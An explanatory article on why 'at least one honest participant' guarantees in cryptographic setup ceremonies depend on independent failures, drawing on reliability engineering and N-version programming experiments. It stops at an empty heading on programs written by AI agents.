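# When "at least one honest participant" fails: shared faults, duplicated identities and AI copies

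## What a one-honest-participant guarantee promises

A one-honest-participant guarantee is a proof that a jointly produced result is secure if at least one contributor behaved honestly, whatever the others did. Cryptographers use such guarantees when useful public data can only be generated from secret numbers that nobody wants to entrust to a single person. This usually happens in a setup ceremony, an event in which participants jointly generate public cryptographic parameters from private secrets. Six participants made the first parameters for the Zcash cryptocurrency in 2016. Ethereum's 2023 ceremony had 141,416 contributors, according to PSE's *Retrospective* (2025), an account by an Ethereum Foundation team that worked on it. Users trust the outcome because so many took part, but a large number of participants helps only if they could not all fail from one cause and were not all controlled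 by one party.

### Why some proofs need a secret

Zero-knowledge proofs let one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *Secure Sampling of Public Parameters for Succinct Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a server that holds a private genetic database and a client who wants a classifier based on it. The client wants to know that the server ran the agreed function on the agreed data, and the server's owner will share the classifier but not the genetic data. A zero-knowledge proof satisfies both. On a blockchain, strangers must also be able to check the proof at any later time, so it has to be one short message. Without some shared setup data, one-message proofs of this kind exist only for statements that the verifier could have checked unaided.

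In some systems the shared data is just a list of unrelated random public values, and making it involves no secret, but checking is slow. Buterin's *How do trusted setups work?* (2022) explains why through the example of a polynomial commitment, a single short value that binds a prover to a whole polynomial and so to all the data its coefficients encode. If the base points behind the commitment are unrelated, the verifier has to work through every one of them, and the work grows with the data. If each base point is the previous one multiplied by the same secret factor, the verifier can use that pattern to finish in constant time. According to *SoK*, a survey of such setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau (2025), projects still accept a setup with a secret because the proofs are shorter and both proving and checking are faster.

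The secret factor is the trapdoor. A commitment is in effect a disguised form of the polynomial's value at that secret point. Only someone who knows the point can arrange for two different polynomials to agree there, and so forge proofs of false statements. In a cryptocurrency, that person could counterfeit money, and Bottinelli (2020), in *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation*, points out that this could happen unnoticed. According to Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*, a post by Zcash's developers, a compromised ceremony allows counterfeiting but leaves users' privacy intact. Bowe, Gabizon and Green (2017), in *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK*, likewise describe a protocol that keeps its zero-knowledge property even when every participant is malicious.

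A bad setup can also cost money when nobody has learned a trapdoor. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) reported in March that attackers had taken $2.26 million from the blockchain application FoomCash by forging withdrawal proofs in a loop. The forgeries worked because two of FoomCash's parameters were the same point on the curve, which made its verifier accept any withdrawal proof. A second application, Veil Cash, lost money through the same fault, and the security firm zkSecurity traced both losses to the setup phase.

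### How the secrets combine

One trusted person could pick the trapdoor, publish the parameters and delete the trapdoor. In a ceremony, participants take turns instead. Each receives the current parameters, picks a new random secret, multiplies the hidden trapdoor by it, passes on the new parameters and erases the secret. This update is the participant's contribution. The final trapdoor is the product of all the secrets, and no participant has seen anyone else's.

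A small example uses the numbers 1 to 10 and multiplication modulo 11, which means multiplying, then dividing by 11 and keeping the remainder. Zero is excluded because a single zero would make the product zero, whatever the other participants drew. Three participants draw the secrets 3, 7 and 4. The product 3 × 7 is 21, which leaves 10, and 10 × 4 is 40, which leaves 7, so the trapdoor is 7.

If the first two participants collude, they know that their secrets multiply to 10 and that the third participant drew uniformly from 1 to 10. The ten possible draws, taken in order, give the trapdoors 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each value appears exactly once, so all ten are equally likely to the colluders, just as they are to an outsider. A million colluders would do no better, because their secrets would still multiply to one known number. The honest participant's place in the queue doesn't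 matter either, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product.

Participants can multiply the trapdoor τ (tau), which none of them may see, by working on it in the exponent. Suppose the public parameters are 2^τ and 2^(τ²), both modulo 23. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps, so the exponents behave like numbers modulo 11. A participant with secret *t* raises the first parameter to the power *t* and the second to the power *t*², which multiplies τ by *t* in both.

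| Participant | Secret | Hidden product so far | Published pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 | 8, 6 |
| Second | 7 | 10 | 12, 2 |
| Third | 4 | 7 | 13, 9 |

The third participant turned 12 and 2 into 13 and 9 without knowing that the hidden product was 10. A prover can likewise commit to the polynomial 2x + 1 using only the public numbers, by computing 13² × 2, which leaves 16. But somebody who knows that the trapdoor is 7 can see that x + 8 also equals 15 at x = 7 and has the same commitment, since 13 × 2⁸ also leaves 16. That person can commit once and later claim either polynomial.

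The numbers in this example are too small to keep the exponent secret, since anyone can try all ten possibilities and find that 2⁷ leaves a remainder of 13. The ten candidates are equally likely only to colluders who know their own secrets but haven't tested guesses against the published pair. Real systems use groups with more than 2²⁵⁰ elements and rest on the assumption that nobody can feasibly recover the exponent from the published values. The secrecy of a real trapdoor is therefore computational, however many honest people contribute.

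### Bias and the public beacon

Taking turns gives later participants an advantage. The third participant in the toy case sees the number 12 before choosing a secret, and can try all ten secrets in private. Choosing 3, 9 or 10 makes the first published number smaller than 5, so the participant can steer the public result without learning the trapdoor. Cohen, Doerner and colleagues (2023) observe in *Guaranteed Output in O(√n) Rounds for Round-Robin Sampling Protocols* that, with real parameters, a malicious participant could use the same method to make the output always end in 0.

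Ben-Sasson and colleagues dealt with this by having every participant commit to a secret before anyone revealed anything. This worked, but all participants had to stay available, with their hardware kept secure, until the procedure was over. If one dropped out, the run was aborted. Electric Coin Company concluded that such a ceremony could not grow beyond a handful of people.

In 2017, Sean Bowe, Ariel Gabizon and Ian Miers published a protocol that replaced the advance commitments with a random beacon, a public source whose value nobody can know before a set time. A coordinator admits participants, passes the parameters along and publishes the record. After the last contribution, the coordinator multiplies the result by the beacon's value. If that value is uniform and independent of everything before it, so is the new product. Whichever of 3, 9 and 10 the last participant picked, all ten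 outcomes are then equally likely.

Bowe (2018), in *Randomness Beacon*, a message to fellow developers, explains that the beacon cannot be a hash of the ceremony's own record, because the last participant could predict it and choose their contribution accordingly. The organisers must also announce the beacon and how they will apply it before they draw it; otherwise they could try several and keep the one they like. Bowe proposed naming a future Bitcoin block and hashing it about 2⁴⁰ times in succession. Adding machines does not speed up that chain of hashes, so a miner who wanted to influence the beacon would have trouble working out in time what result a candidate block would produce.

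A beacon can correct the distribution of the parameters, but it adds no secrecy, so it cannot replace an honest participant. Suppose the beacon's value in the toy case is 6. The trapdoor moves from 7 to 9, because 7 × 6 = 42, which reduces to 9. But everyone can read the 6, so three participants who pool their secrets still know the 7 and can find the new trapdoor with one more multiplication.

Later work suggests that many ceremonies could have done without a beacon. Cohen and colleagues proved that the bias is harmless for the polynomial commitments they studied, because an attacker who could break the biased parameters could break unbiased ones with the same probability. Roughly, colluders know the factor they put in and could divide it out, which leaves them facing the honest participant's uniform secret. In *Snarky Ceremonies* (2021), Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues reached a similar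 result for Groth16, the proof system behind most ceremonies of this type. Their proof also covers ceremonies that did use a beacon, since one can treat it as "an additional malicious party". They also had a practical reason to drop the beacon, since miners can bias one that comes from a recent block.

A Groth16 setup has two phases, a general one that many projects can share and another for the particular program whose runs people will prove. The theorem by Kohlweiss and colleagues requires at least one honest contribution in each phase rather than one overall, so any number of honest contributions to the first phase cannot make up for a second phase that has none.

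### What "honest" covers

In everyday speech an honest participant is one who does not mean to cheat. The proofs need more than that. The one good participant has to

- compute the contribution correctly,
- draw the secret uniformly at random,
- leak nothing about it, and
- erase it afterwards.

Only the computation leaves evidence that outsiders can examine. Each participant attaches a proof that they knew the secret used in their update, that they kept the powers in their proper relation, and that the secret was not zero. The contributions and proofs are published as the ceremony's transcript, which anyone can check. The check catches a last participant who discards all earlier contributions and publishes parameters made from a single secret of their own, a fraud that would succeed without the proofs.

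A transcript cannot prove that a secret was random. If the first two participants in the toy case learn that the third one's random number generator only ever produces 4 or 5, they can narrow ten candidates to two, 7 and 6. The third participant may still have acted in good faith. Bottinelli warns that a flaw in random number generation can make the whole computation worthless even when everybody behaves well.

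A participant can also leak the secret without meaning any harm, by telling a friend or by using a laptop infected with spyware.

Erasing a secret properly is difficult. A program's variables can stay in memory after the function that used them has finished, and some compilers remove the instructions that would overwrite them because the program never reads those variables again. Participants also cannot ordinarily prove that they erased a secret, since digital data can be copied without trace. But as Wang and colleagues note, once any one participant has properly deleted a secret, nobody can recover the trapdoor by corrupting that participant later.

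So "honest" describes a person and their machine together, for as long as the secret exists. Under the theorem, a sincere volunteer whose computer is compromised counts as dishonest.

Election trustees rely on the same guarantee, but their fourth duty is to keep a secret key safe until the count. *REACTIVE* (Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, 2024) describes several schemes, the simplest of which needs every trustee's key for decryption. One trustee who refuses to misuse their key therefore protects the secrecy of all ballots, but one lost key also prevents decryption. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its 2025 election after one of three trustees lost a key (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

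### The protocol and the ceremony

Wang and colleagues distinguish the protocol from the ceremony, which people often call by the same name. The protocol is a mathematical specification of what any group of *n* participants must compute. It assumes conveniences such as a public bulletin board and comes with a security proof. The ceremony is an event at which people carry out the protocol, using software that somebody wrote and machines that somebody built, under a coordinator who decides how to admit them. The one-honest-participant guarantee is a theorem about the protocol, and whether a given ceremony met the theorem's condition is a separate question of fact.

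Either half can fail without the other. The specification behind Zcash's 2016 ceremony included an unneeded element in the public parameters, and the participants produced it as specified. Anyone with that element and one valid proof could have forged other proofs and created coins at will, even if all six participants had been honest in every respect above. Zcash's engineers found the flaw in March 2018 and disclosed it in February 2019, after the network had moved to new parameters. Wang and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone exploited it.

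The same survey lists more than 40 ceremonies and finds much of the evidence missing. Many projects did not keep the intermediate values, and some did not even keep the final result, so nobody can now check their computations, which were the only part of honesty that could ever be checked.

People can avoid depending on others' conduct by taking part themselves. PSE has kept one shared first-phase ceremony open since 2019 so that a project that doubts the existing contributors can add its own contribution and build on the result. The project's members then need to trust only themselves and their equipment, at least for that phase. Users who did not take part have to judge from a list of names whether at least one contributor met all four conditions. A longer list makes that judgement easier only if the contributors are independent of one another.

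## Where independence enters the argument

People who vouch for a ceremony often argue that, with so many participants, at least one must have been honest. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If at least one participant was honest, nobody can learn the trapdoor.
2. N participants contributed.
3. At least one of those N participants was honest.
4. Therefore nobody can learn the trapdoor.

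The theorem establishes premise 1 if the specification is right and the underlying mathematical problem is hard. The transcript supports premise 2, at least as a count of entries. Neither supports premise 3, because the theorem contains no estimate of the probability that at least one participant was honest. The only probabilities in the proof concern the honest participant's random draw and the attacker's chance of guessing it.

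People who took part and are sure of their own machine can vouch for premise 3 themselves. Everyone else has to argue from the number of participants, and needs two more premises to do so: that each participant had a fair chance of being honest, and that the participants' failures were independent. A participant fails if they miss any of the four conditions for honesty, whether through malice or by accident.

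A fair chance that each participant is honest is not enough by itself. If each of ten participants has an 80% chance of being honest, there could still be an 80% chance that all ten are honest and a 20% chance that none is.

### Three things people call independence

In discussions of ceremonies, "independent" can mean that secrets are statistically unrelated, that failures have no shared cause, or that participants have different controllers. A controller is the person or organisation that decides what a participant does, whatever name the participant appears under. Each of the following ceremonies lacks exactly one of these kinds of independence.

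| Ceremony | Secrets unrelated | No shared fault | Separate controllers | Trapdoor safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten strangers roll dice for their secrets, but all use a program that sends the secrets to an attacker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| One careful person rolls dice for ten machines with different hardware and software | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ten strangers use different, sound machines, and the last picks a secret after studying the earlier results | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if another of the ten is honest |

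The last ceremony is safe because only the honest participant's secret has to be random, and the bias that a late colluder adds doesn't reveal the trapdoor. This reasoning fails if the honest participant's secret depends on a colluder's. For example, if their laptops are copies of each other, down to the state of the random number generator, both will draw the same secret. The colluder will then know the honest participant's secret, so it no longer protects the trapdoor.

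Ethereum developers discussed the ceremony with one careful person when they were planning their own. In *Sharding multi-party computation ceremony*, a thread on a research forum, someone suggested that one contributor could run a varied set of computers. The reply was that, as far as trust goes, this adds only one participant. Someone also warned in the thread that if everyone runs the same client program, the ceremony has a single point of failure, which a ceremony is supposed to remove.

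A common controller is also a shared cause of failure, since a single decision to keep the secrets makes every participant fail. It deserves separate treatment because the remedies differ. Varied software and hardware make a common accident less likely but don't constrain someone who owns all the machines. Recruiting strangers guards against a common owner, but the strangers may all download the same faulty program. Wang and colleagues recommend using several implementations to guard against software bugs and choosing participants with different backgrounds and interests to guard against collusion. For its 2016 ceremony, Zcash recruited the whistleblower Edward Snowden and the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, who was openly critical of it.

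### Common cause and common mode

Reliability engineers have studied shared failures for decades, mostly in nuclear plants and aircraft. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *common cause failures* (2015) as failures of several items that result from a single cause and would otherwise be considered independent. Common-mode failures are those in which several items fail in the same way.

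The definitions differ on whether a common mode implies a common cause. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014) requires a single event or cause, while the International Organization for Standardization's definition, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures*, allows different causes. *Technical Note*, an article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, criticized the lack of a standard definition of common-cause failure.

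When analysing a ceremony, it is useful to distinguish the cause of a failure from its mode, meaning the form it takes. Two participants who each forget to wipe a disk fail in the same mode, but by coincidence. A malicious software update that copies one participant's secret and weakens another's random number generator is a single cause that produces two modes of failure. Somebody who looks only for identical symptoms would miss the update and might wrongly infer that the unwiped disks had a common cause.

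The ISO definition of a common-cause failure, which appears in IADC Lexicon's *Common Cause Failure*, also requires that the failures are not consequences of one another, which excludes chain reactions. In a ceremony, each participant opens a file that others have worked on, so a malicious contributor could in principle send a file that infects the next machine, which infects the one after it. Such a chain reaction would defeat the argument from numbers just as well as a common-cause failure would.

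### The chance that everyone fails

Suppose that each of N participants fails with probability q. The chance that all N fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first did, times the chance that the third fails given that the first two did, and so on. If the failures are independent, each of these conditional chances is still q, and the product is q^N. For ten participants who each fail with probability 0.2, the product is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

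Without independence, the individual chances of failure only set limits on the chance that all participants fail together. That chance cannot exceed the smallest individual chance, but it can equal it if everyone else fails whenever the most reliable participant does. In the example, it could be as high as one in five, about two million times the figure under independence. It could also be zero. For instance, if an attacker can afford to bribe one of two participants but never both, the two never fail together.

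A new participant lowers the guaranteed bound on the chance that everyone failed only if they are more reliable than every earlier participant. This is why taking part oneself is so effective. A contributor who estimates their own chance of failure at one in 10,000 can conclude that the chance that everyone failed is no higher, whatever the others did.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how much the estimated failure rate of flight-control software depends on the same assumption of independence. They considered three versions of a program that vote on every output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one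 in a hundred million. Without that assumption, they found, the chance could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred.

The simplest model of a shared cause adds one number. With probability c, something happens that makes every participant fail. Otherwise they fail independently with probability q each. The chance that all of them fail is then

c + (1 − c)q^N.

With c = 0.01 and q = 0.2, the figures are as follows.

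| Participants | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0496 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0179 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.0103 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.0100001 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁶⁹⁹ | 0.0100000 |

With ten participants, a 1% shared risk raises the chance that all of them fail from one in ten million to one in a hundred. Adding another 990 participants lowers that chance by about one in ten million. Even with three participants, the shared cause accounts for more than half of the risk.

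The newcomers contribute so little because a tenth participant matters only if the other nine have failed. Nine independent failures would be very unlikely, so if all nine did fail, the shared cause is almost certainly to blame, and it probably affects the tenth as well. Given nine failures, the chance that the tenth also fails is above 99.99%, compared with 20.8% when we don't know whether the others failed.

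The shared cause can also be a flaw that was already in a program when the ceremony began, with c standing for an observer's uncertainty about whether the flaw was there. The failures are still dependent for that observer, because learning that one user's secret leaked would make them suspect that the program was flawed and that other users' secrets had leaked too.

Engineers often express the shared risk as a fraction of all failures. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of three redundant components that each fail one time in a thousand. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a billion. If 1% of a component's failures come from a cause that also disables the other two, all three fail together about one time in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. The handbook adds that such causes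 become more dominant as the number of redundant components grows.

Splitting the participants between separate causes of failure helps far more than adding participants. Suppose that five of the ten participants use one program and five use another, and that each program has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. All five members of a given group fail with probability 0.0103. If the two groups are independent, all ten participants fail with probability 0.0103², or about one in 9,400. Using a second program therefore makes it about ninety times less likely that all ten fail. But this calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and experiments with separately written programs have found that their failures coincide more often than independence would predict.

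Estimating c is hard. Nuclear regulators and their advisers from several countries exchange records of common-cause failures, which are rare but can seriously affect a plant's safety systems (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026, *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*). Ceremonies cannot produce comparable statistics, because someone who had learned a trapdoor could use it unnoticed. Even where failures are visible, a long record without any is weak evidence. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, engineers could test for a hundred years and most likely never see a joint failure.

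Any value of c is therefore a judgement, and a very small value needs a lot of justification. Anyone who claims a risk of about one in ten million for a ceremony with ten participants has to be confident that the combined probability of all shared causes is lower than that.

### Listing groups instead of counting heads

The formula assumes that participants are interchangeable and that a shared cause affects either all of them or none. Real causes affect only some groups of participants. Researchers in cryptography, distributed computing and reliability engineering have each developed a way to describe this by listing combinations of participants instead of counting them.

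Cryptographers usually specify a threshold, such as "at most t of the n participants cheat". But some participants may be more likely to cheat than others, as Hirt (2001) notes in *Multi-party computation*. In 1997 Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer replaced the threshold with an adversary structure, a list of all the groups that may cheat together without breaking the protocol's security. If a group is on the list, so is every smaller group inside it. A protocol can then tolerate a large group of likely colluders without also tolerating a smaller group whose members are unlikely to conspire.

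For a one-honest-participant guarantee, the adversary structure lists every group of participants except the full set. If the participants are Ana, Ben and Chloe, any two of them may cheat, but not all three. The guarantee holds exactly when the group that failed is on this list.

To judge a real ceremony, an analyst needs a second list, of the groups that could plausibly fail together. Suppose that Ana and Ben use program X and Chloe uses program Y. If the analyst thinks that either program might be faulty, but not both, and sets other failures aside, the plausible groups are Ana with Ben, and Chloe alone. Both groups are in the adversary structure, so the guarantee covers this ceremony. If both programs might be faulty, all three participants form a plausible group and the guarantee no longer covers the ceremony. Coverage therefore depends on whether the full set of participants is on the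 analyst's list, not on how many participants there are.

Hirt and Maurer also proved which lists a protocol can tolerate when attackers have unlimited computing power. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer restate the results in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*. If attackers can only read what their victims know, participants can compute every function securely if and only if no two groups on the list together include everybody. If attackers can also make their victims misbehave, the condition becomes that no three groups together include everybody.

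The one-honest list fails even the weaker test, because two of its pairs, Ana and Ben and then Ben and Chloe, together include everyone in the ceremony. One-honest guarantees still exist because they assume an attacker with limited computing power. For example, Katz, Ostrovsky and Smith (2003) constructed protocols that withstand n − 1 malicious participants out of n, as long as certain mathematical problems are hard.

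An adversary structure is a list without probabilities, and a group is either on it or not. Junqueira and Marzullo, in *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures*, bring in a target level of reliability. They were looking for an alternative to the assumption that at most t of n computers fail, which suits machines with equal and independent chances of failure. Their basic unit is the core, a group of machines that meets two requirements:

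- the chance that all its members fail is small enough to meet the target, and
- removing any one member would make that chance too large.

The example has six computers. Two are robust and are at different sites under different managers. The other four share a room and a manager, and if one of them fails, so do the rest. Each core consists of the two robust computers and any one of the four. Adding a second computer from the room doesn't make the group more reliable.

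If these six machines were contributors to a ceremony, a one-honest guarantee would meet the target exactly when the contributors included a core. The two robust machines and one machine from the room would be enough, but one robust machine and the whole room would not, even though that group has five contributors instead of three. If, for illustration, each robust machine had a 1% chance of failing and the room had a 10% chance, all three contributors in the first group would fail together once in 100,000 times, and all five in the second once in 1,000.

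Finding cores is easy if each machine has a single relevant attribute, which Junqueira and Marzullo call its colour. Machines of the same colour tend to fail together, and different colours fail independently. An analyst can then add machines of different colours until the product of the colours' failure chances is small enough. In a ceremony, the colour might be the client program. But participants who run different clients may still share an operating system, chip maker or employer. *Coping with Dependent Process Failures*, by Junqueira, Marzullo and Voelker, shows that finding a smallest core is NP-hard in the general case, so no known method stays fast as the number of machines grows. With a dozen participants, an analyst can still check every combination.

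### Listing causes

Reliability engineers list causes rather than participants. They draw a fault tree, which traces the event they want to prevent back to basic events that they don't break down further. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the unwanted event, with none that could be left out. If the unwanted event is that every participant fails, each minimal cut set is a combination of causes that is just enough to make them all fail.

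Take Ana, Ben and Chloe again, and let A, B and C stand for a personal slip by each of them, such as keeping the secret. X and Y now stand for a fatal flaw in the program of that name. Ana fails if A or X is the case, Ben fails if B or X is, and Chloe fails if C or Y is. Ana and Ben therefore both fail if X is the case, or if A and B both are. Combining this with Chloe's two ways of failing gives four minimal cut sets:

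- X and C
- X and Y
- A, B and C
- A, B and Y

No single cause is enough. But if Chloe switches to program X, the only minimal cut sets left are X on its own and the combination of A, B and C. If another thousand people then join with program X, the second set grows to 1,003 personal slips, while X is still sufficient on its own. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe sorting minimal cut sets by the number of events they contain, which would put X first.

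The theorem's condition fails exactly when every cause in at least one minimal cut set is present. The same tree also gives the sets of causes whose joint absence guarantees that the condition holds. For the ceremony with two programs, these are A with X, B with X, and C with Y. Each participant has one such set, because the theorem requires only one person who makes no slip and uses a sound program.

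An analyst can also start from a broader event, "somebody can forge proofs". A flaw in the protocol is then a minimal cut set by itself, because it is enough to cause the event however many participants are honest. The unneeded element in Zcash's 2016 parameters was such a flaw.

A list of cut sets can only be as complete as the analyst's list of causes. The NASA manual addresses this by adding a separate entry to the tree for shared causes not included elsewhere in it. In a ceremony, that entry corresponds to c in the formula, and its probability is just as much a matter of judgement.

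### Can extra participants hurt?

In the Ethereum thread, one contributor defended a large ceremony by arguing that there was "not much to lose by adding more participants". This is right about the secrecy of the trapdoor, whether or not participants fail independently. If a ceremony already has an honest participant, it still has one after somebody else joins. So the chance that everyone fails cannot rise unless the newcomer causes an honest participant to fail, for example by passing on an infected file.

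The argument is about adding one person to a given ceremony, so it doesn't follow that the larger of two different ceremonies is safer. Organisers who want a crowd may steer everyone to one convenient web page, and a ceremony with a thousand people using that page can be less safe than one with ten people split between two programs. In the examples above, all thousand people fail about once in a hundred times, while all ten fail about once in 9,400.

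A better argument for large ceremonies is that a big enough crowd will include people who don't use the official program. Suppose that one participant in a thousand writes their own, and that these people fail with probability 0.2, independently of one another. If the official program is fatally flawed, each participant still has a 0.08% chance of being honest. With ten participants, everyone almost certainly fails. With 1,000, the chance that everyone fails drops to about 45%, and with Ethereum's 141,416 it is practically zero. Ethereum's ceremony did have such variety. Wang and colleagues count ten implementations of its software.

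This is a good reason to keep a ceremony open to many people, but the exceptions provide the safety. If organisers deliberately recruit one such outsider, the chance that the flaw defeats everyone falls to 20%. They would need about 2,000 ordinary recruits to achieve the same. A crowd gives no protection against causes that have no exceptions, such as a flaw in the specification or a controller who submitted every entry.

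A large number of participants can distort people's judgement of the risk. A user who multiplies the failure chances of 1,000 participants gets a decimal that starts with almost 700 zeros, when the true risk may be one in a hundred. According to Wang and colleagues, some systems have billions of dollars at stake if their setup is compromised. A project that believes the tiny figure has no reason to pay for a second implementation or an outside audit, or to use a slower proof system without a trapdoor. At a risk of one in a hundred, all three could be worthwhile.

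## Why separately written programs fail together

A second program protects a ceremony only if its faults differ from those of the first. Engineers have long tried to achieve this by having separate teams write the same program without talking to each other. In N-version programming, several such versions run on the same input, and the system adopts the majority answer. By the 1980s, the Airbus A310 was using two programs to control its slats and flaps, and signals in the Gothenburg area turned red whenever two programs disagreed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes both systems and tests the assumption behind them, that programs written separately also fail independently.

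### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program received simulated radar points and a set of parameters, checked 15 geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The students could consult any books, but not one another.

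Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared 241 output values with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst, with 9,656 failures, was right more than 99% of the time. Given each program's failure rate, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests if their failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

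The shared faults turned up at both universities, so a common education doesn't explain them either. The student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at two national research laboratories, wrote a program with several faults that other students' programs also had. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest.

One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at an end of the line and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 tests because of this, and another failed 37, all of which the first program also failed.

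The same fault doesn't always make programs fail together, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 tests, but it made more than one of them fail the same test only eight times. Different faults can also make programs fail the same test. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, counts at most four programs with the same or a very similar fault, so the tests that eight programs failed must have triggered at least two different faults. Anyone who looked only for identical bugs in the source code would therefore misjudge how often the programs fail together.

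### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students objected that the programs were small class assignments, that 200 entry tests were too few, and that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found hardly any identical faults.

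*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that the students had tested their programs before the entry tests, and that the average failure rate of 0.0007 was lower than any the critics had published. The UCLA team had reported how many faults its programs shared but not how often the programs failed together, so it hadn't tested whether they failed independently. Its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, used a process close to UCLA's and also found that failures were dependent.

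All these experiments used students, so they don't show how professionals would have done. Knight and Leveson suspected that professionals would make fewer random errors, so shared errors might make up a larger part of the total. But they limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied.

Bishop raises a more specific doubt about the size of the effect. The launch program combines many conditions with "or", so one true condition masks errors in the others. An error shows only on inputs that make all the other conditions false. Those inputs are the same for every program, so unrelated errors tend to show up together. Bishop estimates that this could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred, enough to explain the whole excess of 1986. Later experiments on tasks with little masking of this kind still found dependent failures, so the dependence itself is well supported, but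 the factor of ten may be specific to the launch task.

### Why separation is not enough

A year before the experiment was published in full, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. The explanation uses the difficulty of an input, which is the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it.

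Suppose that half of all inputs are easy, with a difficulty of 1%, and half are hard, with a difficulty of 19%. A random program then fails on a random input 10% of the time. Two separately written programs both fail with probability 0.01², or 0.0001, on an easy input and 0.19², or 0.0361, on a hard one. The average is 0.0181, almost twice the 0.01 we would get if the programs failed independently.

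The general rule for two programs is

chance that both fail = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

In the example, both difficulties are 0.09 from the mean of 0.1, so the variance is 0.09² = 0.0081 and the sum is 0.01 + 0.0081 = 0.0181.

On any particular input, the two programs in this example fail independently. The dependence arises because we don't know which input comes next. If one program fails, there is a 95% chance that the input is hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 10% to 18.1%. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

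Even reliable programs can fail together. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a program fails on average on two of every 10,000 inputs, and the designers want a voting system that fails on fewer than one in a billion. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough. When some inputs are harder than others, to a degree Eckhardt and Lee considered reasonable, the system needs seventeen.

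The earlier formula for a shared cause, c + (1 − c)q^N, is the special case of this model in which a fraction c of situations has a difficulty of 100% and the rest have a difficulty of q. The experiments suggest that there are also many situations of intermediate difficulty, which some programmers handle correctly and others do not.

In a ceremony, a hard input corresponds to a requirement that programmers easily get wrong. Wiping a secret from memory is a plausible example, because programmers working independently can all overlook that a compiler may remove the code that does the wiping.

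### Different methods on purpose

If programmers tend to find the same inputs hard, organisers can look for others who will struggle with different ones. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each input then has a separate difficulty for each method. The chance that two programs, one from each method, both fail on the same input is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

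Suppose that method A has the difficulties from the example, 1% and 19%, and that method B has them reversed. Programs from either method still fail 10% of the time on average. But on every input, the chance that a program from A and a program from B both fail is 0.01 × 0.19, or 0.0019, about a fifth of the 0.01 expected if their failures were independent.

In practice, separately written programs sometimes fail together less often than chance would predict. Bishop describes an experiment with reactor-protection programs in which a faulty function in one program could only err by returning 1, while the matching function in another could only err by returning 0. Since the correct answer was always 0 or 1, the two functions were never wrong together.

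It is hard to know in advance which methods will complement each other like this. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that estimating the difficulty of even one input would require many separately written programs. Organisers can therefore have good reasons to insist on different methods without knowing how much safer the result will be.

### Programs written by AI agents

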